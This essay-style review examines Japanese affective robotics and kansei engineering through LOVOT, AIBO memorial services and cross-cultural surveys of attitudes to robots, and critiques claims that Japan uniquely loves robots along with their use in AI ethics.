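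Lévy argues that kansei engineering connects design details with the impressions people put into words, which may differ from their kansei. Nagamachi and Lokman admit that nobody knows whether a word calls up the same image for two people. They expect kansei to vary between countries, but think that some kinds, such as those concerning colour, are nearly universal.

The two fields also overlap in practice. When Affectiva records viewers' faces to test an advertisement, it uses affective computing to study a question that kansei engineers ask. In *Kansei for the Digital Era*, a review of kansei research, Schütte, Lokman and colleagues (2024) cover both physiological and psychological methods and report that the field's tools now include artificial intelligence and virtual reality.

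### The emotional robot report of 1985

Before affective computing had a name, some Japanese researchers were already asking what people feel. In the 1980s the games company Namco sponsored a project on "the world of emotional robots", run by Japan's Foundation for Advancement of International Science. The project brought together an environmental scientist, a mental health specialist, a researcher on animal behaviour and a philosopher of science. Their 1985 report defined an emotional robot as one that fulfils people's emotional desires, can read human emotions and has emotions of its own.

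Picard set out her three aims ten years later, and two of them, recognising emotion and perhaps having it, match the report. In their 2021 study of memorial services for robot pets, White and Katsuno note that Picard's other aim was for computers to express emotion, whereas the Japanese team wanted robots to satisfy an emotional need. White and Katsuno connect the Japanese aim with the later effort to give companion robots *seimeikan*, a "sense of life", through amusing and comforting contact with their owners.

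The report deserves more than the footnote it gets in the 2022 essay. It supports White and Katsuno's claim that Japanese researchers took up emotion early, but it complicates their comparison because reading emotions was also a Japanese goal. It is not evidence that Picard borrowed the idea, since two groups could easily have arrived at such general aims separately.

### LOVOT

LOVOT, the furry robot on wheels made by Groove X, combines the two kinds of engineering. On one side, White and Katsuno describe a camera in the horn on its head and a memory for up to 1,000 faces. The robot also ranks the people around it, giving the highest rating to those who treat it best, for instance by regularly stroking it. On the other side, it has soft fur, a body as warm as a baby's and a nose that vibrates when pressed. White and Katsuno see these features as part of what makes it typical of kansei engineering,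 and in 2019 it won the grand prize in the Japan Society of Kansei Engineering's award for cute design. The ranking closely connects the two sides, because the robot uses the stroking that comforts its owner as data.

In White's *The Future of LOVOT*, a fan called Aya pokes a LOVOT's nose and it makes a sound something like an irritated giggle. When she strokes its belly, its eyes slowly close. Aya has no interest in technology and cannot explain why the robot moves her, but she compares the affection to what people get from a dog, a cat or another person.

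In *Haptic Creatures*, Katsuno and White allow that some robots designed to comfort people through touch can also read emotion, so LOVOT can be both a haptic creature and an emotionally intelligent robot. Their main example of a haptic creature is Qoobo, a headless cushion with a tail that responds to stroking. Katsuno introduced it to twenty people at a university workshop in 2019, and three of them took it home. One student, who missed her family's cat, felt comforted when the tail brushed her arm, but noticed that Qoobo never grew warm or came closer. Another, who reached for it after losing a video game, preferred it to Apple's voice assistant, Siri, whose wrong answers reminded her that it was a program. These few accounts can't show how common such reactions are, but they suggest how a robot can comfort someone without identifying an emotion.

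LOVOT's owners had a similar experience. The robot's expression reading was still inactive when the essay was written, so any attachment they felt did not depend on it.

The current model, LOVOT 3.0, has much stronger hardware. *Introducing Lovot 3.0*, an article reposted by Robots Around the House, says that Groove X announced the model in May 2024 and gave it a graphics processor because the older chips could not keep up with advances in image recognition. Groove X's *Emotional Robotics* lists a camera that sees in all directions, a microphone that locates voices and a thermal camera that tells people from objects, and says the technology is there partly "to understand you". This equipment could support expression reading, but its presence does not show that the company has switched the function on.

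Groove X still relies heavily on touch. Its owner's manual, *LIFE with LOVOT* (2025), recommends at least fifteen minutes of contact a day and, if possible, daily cuddles for the first month. The robot is also gaining more practical uses. In 2021 the Government of Japan's *A Robot that Nurtures Love* introduced LOVOT as a robot with "no real practical purpose". AI News NQ Analysis (2026), summarising a company announcement, reported that LOVOT 3.0 would detect when a person had fallen, approach them while making supportive sounds and alert the family by phone. Detecting a fall, like reading an emotion, requires inferring a person's condition from sensors, but a relative can check whether someone is lying on the floor.

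## The idea that Japan loves robots, and the use of culture in AI ethics

Many writers on Japanese robotics assume that people in Japan are unusually fond of robots, and explain this by religion and popular culture. In Shinto, spirits called *kami* can live in rivers, trees and mountains, so it is not strange for a machine to have one too. Christianity reserves souls for humans, and a person who builds a humanlike machine may seem to be usurping God's role. In popular culture, Astro Boy, the robot hero of Tezuka Osamu's comics, feels emotions and fights crime, whereas Hollywood's best-known robot is the Terminator. On this account, it is natural for Japanese engineers to want to build a robot with *kokoro*, or heart, and for the public to welcome it.

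Japanese and foreign writers have both made this argument. In 1928 the robot builder Nishimura Makoto wrote that if humans are nature's children, artificial humans are "nature's grandchildren". In 1983 the essayist Yamamoto Shichihei traced Japan's ease with robots to Confucianism. White and Katsuno write that Japanese roboticists and the foreign scholars who study them have often presented the country's technology through images of affection between humans and robots.

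*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) reports that Japanese researchers commonly cited Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to holding animistic beliefs. Several robotics professors and students also said that comic-book robots had drawn them to the field as children, though other researchers doubted this.

### Writing against culture

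White and Katsuno call the contrast between East and West an "overly common trope". Many of the kansei engineering researchers who contrasted Japanese heart with Western rationality also thought Japanese sensitivity was especially valuable in an environmental crisis. This version also ranks the two sides, because it presents Japan as having something the rest of the world lacks.

Critics of self-Orientalising worry that such researchers accept a division that outsiders drew. Western writers long described the East as emotional and the West as rational, usually to the East's disadvantage. Someone who replies that emotion is better reverses the ranking but still accepts the division. Some, including one of the essay's reviewers, saw this tendency in the decision to leave "kansei" untranslated.

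Lila Abu-Lughod argued in "Writing against Culture" (1991) that separating people into cultures itself implies a hierarchy. If she is right, reversing the ranking is not enough. Dividing people into "the Japanese" and "Westerners" hides the differences within each group and encourages comparison between the two. One of her remedies was to write about particular people and their circumstances instead of typical members of a culture.

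White and Katsuno take a milder position and want to diversify the concept of culture instead of dropping it. They want to keep it because companies increasingly rely on universal models of emotion, and examples from different places help critics challenge those models. Critics who stopped discussing cultural difference altogether would find it harder to explain what a universal model leaves out.

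### A memorial service for 109 robot dogs

White and Katsuno make a fuller case against the animism explanation in their 2021 study of memorial services for AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Sony released AIBO in 1999, and the first 5,000 sold out in Japan in twenty minutes. Sony discontinued the line in 2006 and stopped repairing the robots, which distressed many owners. Norimatsu Nobuyuki, a former Sony employee, then set up a repair company, A-FUN, which took parts from "organ donors", its term for robots beyond repair. He asked a Buddhist priest, Ōi Bungen, to hold services for owners who found it hard to part with their robots.

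White attended the sixth service, in April 2018, at which Ōi chanted for 109 robots before about fifty people. A-FUN's employees outnumbered the owners and afterwards packed up the robots for use in repairs. White and Katsuno show that people had recently and deliberately created much of what might look like pure animism in the scene. Ōi wrote the closing prayer himself and included a passage on the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Norimatsu told White and Katsuno that the services had contributed to Sony's decision to bring AIBO back in 2018.

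Sony's engineers also designed AIBO to win affection by giving it *seimeikan*, a "sense of life", which depended on surprise and charm as well as lifelike movement. They rewrote two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics so that AIBO would love its owners and listen to their "sloppy talk", but would sometimes say "nasty things" back. A Sony employee later called *seimeikan* the key to finding out what kind of robot could become a member of the family.

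Ōi's Buddhist training had taught him that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have the Buddha-nature, but he told White and Katsuno that he had not understood this until he felt it with AIBO. In his case the robot gave meaning to the belief, which is the reverse of the animism explanation, in which the belief makes people receptive to the robot. Matsunaga, a media technology consultant and early adopter of companion robots, said he thinks his possessions have spirit "because I want to think so". White and Katsuno conclude that sensing life in a robot is a capacity that people learn and that engineers and companies try to cultivate.

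The study explains convincingly how attachment can grow, but it does not show that tradition is unimportant. People in Japan have held services for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, and they hold similar rites for dolls. Norimatsu and Ōi therefore had a familiar ceremony to adapt, which a repair company in Ohio would not have had. The people the study mainly relies on are also enthusiasts, and White and Katsuno do not compare them with AIBO owners abroad or with Japanese people who find robot pets silly. Ōi said in his prayer that a "sensibility particular to Japanese" could save civilisation. White and Katsuno reject that kind of national claim, but they also warn that scholars who only criticise talk of spirits may explain away the pleasure people take in their robots.

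### Surveys of attitudes to robots

The first surveys did not support the common claim that Japanese people feel more positive about robots than people elsewhere. In *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) gave the Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them university students. The scale has 14 items covering interaction with robots, their influence on society and their emotions. The Japanese participants were significantly more worried about robots' influence on society than the other two groups.

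*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) used the scale with 467 people from seven countries. About half were recruited through universities and the rest through online communities of AIBO fans, 149 of whom were not Japanese. Scores ranged from 1 to 5, with higher scores being more negative. Japan averaged 1.75 for interacting with robots. The United States (1.49) and Britain (1.67) were less negative, and Mexico was the most negative at 3.64, though only 21 Mexicans took part. Japan had the most negative score on robots' emotions, 2.84, but only the difference from Germany was statistically significant.

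The researchers concluded that the Japanese were concerned about robots' effect on society, as in 2005. Their figures hardly support this, since Japan's score on that part of the scale was the third lowest of the seven and significantly better than Germany's. The published tables are also inconsistent. Japan's overall average for interaction is given as 1.75, which should lie between the averages for its two subgroups, but those are 2.07 and 3.23. The study is reasonable evidence against the idea that Japan is unique in loving robots, but it cannot support a precise ranking of countries.

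MacDorman and his colleagues added a measure that relies less on what people are willing to say. They compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University, 95 per cent of whom were men. Besides answering questions, the participants took implicit association tests, in which they sorted pictures and words as quickly as possible by pressing one of two keys. Someone who sorts faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones probably associates robots with unpleasantness.

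The Japanese academics reported far more experience with robots than the Americans did, but only slightly warmer feelings toward them. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefers people) to +3 (strongly prefers robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. In the implicit test, both groups associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, to about the same degree. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so somewhat more strongly. Such tests can pick up associations that people have absorbed from films or news but do not endorse, so they do not reveal a truer attitude than the stated one.

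MacDorman and colleagues suggest that economics and policy may explain Japan's many robots better than affection does. Japanese companies tended to retrain workers whom robots replaced, while American companies more often dismissed them, and the Japanese government hoped that robots would help care for an ageing population. However, in the same article they also say that an android double would not threaten a Japanese person's sense of self as it would a "Judeo-Christian" one, a claim they did not test with any of their measures.

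A later comparison of Japan with the Netherlands had a similar result. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, recruited 669 people for two online experiments, but only 320 completed both the questionnaire and the implicit tests. They report that the Japanese participants had more positive stated attitudes, but the overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in both experiments (p = 0.051 and 0.086). In the second, the published average totals were almost identical (36.30 for the Japanese and 36.14 for the Dutch). The differences were clearer on single parts of the scale, robots' emotions in the first experiment and interaction with robots in the second. The implicit tests showed a slight preference for humans in both countries and no significant difference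 between them.

Diana and colleagues also found that Dutch participants with more negative stated attitudes toward robots tended to show a stronger implicit preference for humans (correlations of 0.23 to 0.31). The Japanese participants showed no such link. One possible reason is that some of them answered the questionnaire according to what they thought people in Japan were supposed to feel, but the study cannot confirm this.

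### Humanlike robots

The evidence for a cultural difference is stronger when researchers ask specifically about humanlike robots. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) reports three experiments, each with about 400 people from the United States and Japan. Participants saw a picture of a robot and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel with it. The researchers converted these ratings into a comfort score from 0 to 10.

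In the first experiment, Americans were more comfortable than Japanese participants with two robots that look little like people. The Americans' comfort dropped sharply for Nadine, an android with lifelike skin and hair, while the Japanese participants' comfort did not fall significantly. The Japanese participants took that survey in English, but human likeness also mattered more to Americans in the later experiments, which surveyed the Japanese participants in Japanese.

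| What participants saw | Average comfort, United States | Average comfort, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Kuri, a small robot with few human features | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| Nadine, a lifelike android | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| A photograph of a woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| The same photograph, labelled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| *Third experiment* | | |
| Pepper, described as lacking emotional abilities | 6.78 | 5.02 |
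| Pepper, described as understanding and expressing emotions | 5.86 | 5.64 |

The third experiment bears most directly on artificial emotional intelligence. Giving Pepper emotional abilities made American participants less comfortable with it and Japanese participants more comfortable, although the Japanese increase was only marginally significant before the researchers adjusted for age and gender. Even so, the Japanese participants were no more comfortable with the emotional Pepper than the Americans were.

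Castelo and Sarvary suggest that Japanese people accept emotional robots because they see them as more alive. Japanese participants rated the extent to which robots have a soul at 2.93 out of 10 on average, and Americans rated it at 0.71. The gap is large, but 2.93 is still low if Japanese people are supposed to be animists. Among Japanese participants who read about the emotional Pepper, belief that robots have a mind, soul and consciousness correlated with comfort at 0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. In the second experiment, nationality still predicted comfort after the researchers controlled for how lifelike people found robots. Seeing robots as alive may therefore be part of the explanation, but other things must matter too.

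The experiments also do not connect that perception to Shinto, since Castelo and Sarvary report no measure of religious belief. They call Shinto Japan's official religion, although the country has had none since the Second World War. Their results still make it hard to dismiss cultural difference altogether. White and Katsuno can accept these results, because they object to treating "East" and "West" as explanations and do not claim that everyone responds to robots in the same way. Castelo and Sarvary themselves stress that many individuals in each country went against the average.

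All these studies came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most participants judged pictures or the general idea of a robot. The studies are good evidence against an old stereotype, but weak evidence of how people in Japan now feel about AI systems they talk to every day.

### The essay's own generalisation

White and Katsuno sometimes make the kind of generalisation they oppose, as when they infer the habits of Japan's engineers from the words *chinō* (intelligence) and *kokoro* (mind). The inference is doubtful for *chinō*, whose two characters mean "know" and "ability" and which forms part of the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. It is more plausible for *kokoro*, which covers both heart and mind.

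White and Katsuno suggest a more specific history in a footnote, where they say that Wiener's visit to Japan in 1956 stimulated much of the early translation of scientific work on AI. An account of which researchers read that work, and what they built, would explain more than a definition of *kokoro* can. White and Katsuno could keep the weaker claim that the word gave some engineers a convenient way to describe a project they already had reasons to pursue. That would fit their AIBO study, in which people use old ideas for new purposes.

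Later scholars have also found the habit hard to avoid. In *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, Schneider and Yu (2025) introduce ten articles on how people in Asia imagine AI. They share White and Katsuno's aim of getting beyond Western fantasies of Asia as an exotic "Other", though they do not cite the paper. Yet they conclude that "Asian perspectives value relational ethics, moral governance, and social harmony", and trace these to Confucianism, Buddhist ethics and "techno-animism", among other sources.

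The articles that Schneider and Yu introduce support White and Katsuno's case for looking at differences within a country. Victor Marquet-Saget finds that Japanese animated films often balance friendly AI characters with fear of what humans have created, which complicates the contrast between Astro Boy and the Terminator. Diletta Fabiani studies Japanese government statements from 2021 to 2024 and concludes that the government, more than the population, is promoting AI. Yi Yang describes Chinese technology workers who use satire to contest their employers' visions of AI. Schneider and Yu nevertheless return to a regional generalisation when they sum up.

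### What designers and regulators can do with culture

White and Katsuno hope that developers will "better incorporate aspects of cultural diversity" into emotional technology, but they do not explain how. If designers of a companion robot for care homes in Osaka believe that Japanese people love robots, they may not ask the residents what they think. A designer who took the essay seriously would ask residents, relatives and staff separately, and might learn that some residents enjoy stroking the robot but object to its camera. That is useful advice, though good designers might do the same without any theory of culture.

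The essay also gives no rule for deciding which differences matter. Age, gender, religion, region and experience with robots could all divide users into smaller groups, and a company cannot build a separate product for each. A regulator has a harder problem, because a law normally applies to everyone in a country. The regulator could require companies to test a system on the kinds of people who will use it, and reject national stereotypes as evidence of consent. These measures are compatible with the essay, but White and Katsuno do not propose them.

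Another way to use culture in AI ethics is to borrow ideas from particular Japanese philosophers. Watsuji Tetsurō, for example, argued in the 1930s that ethics concerns the relations between people and cannot start from the isolated individual. A regulator who applied his view to cameras that read shoppers' emotions would ask how the cameras affect life in a shared street, as well as whether each shopper has consented. This is more useful to a regulator than a general call for diversity, because it identifies a kind of harm that rules based on individual consent may not cover.

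Drawing on philosophers such as Watsuji risks treating them as representative of everyone in Japan. Watsuji developed his ideas partly by arguing with European thinkers such as Kant and Heidegger, so even calling them "Japanese" leaves out some of their history. An emphasis on community can also give officials an excuse to override a person who objects to being watched. White and Katsuno's approach guards better against both dangers but offers less guidance on what a good rule would contain. A regulator could still use Watsuji's argument without claiming that it expresses a national character, since whether emotion-reading cameras harm a shared street does not depend on how many Japanese people agree with him.
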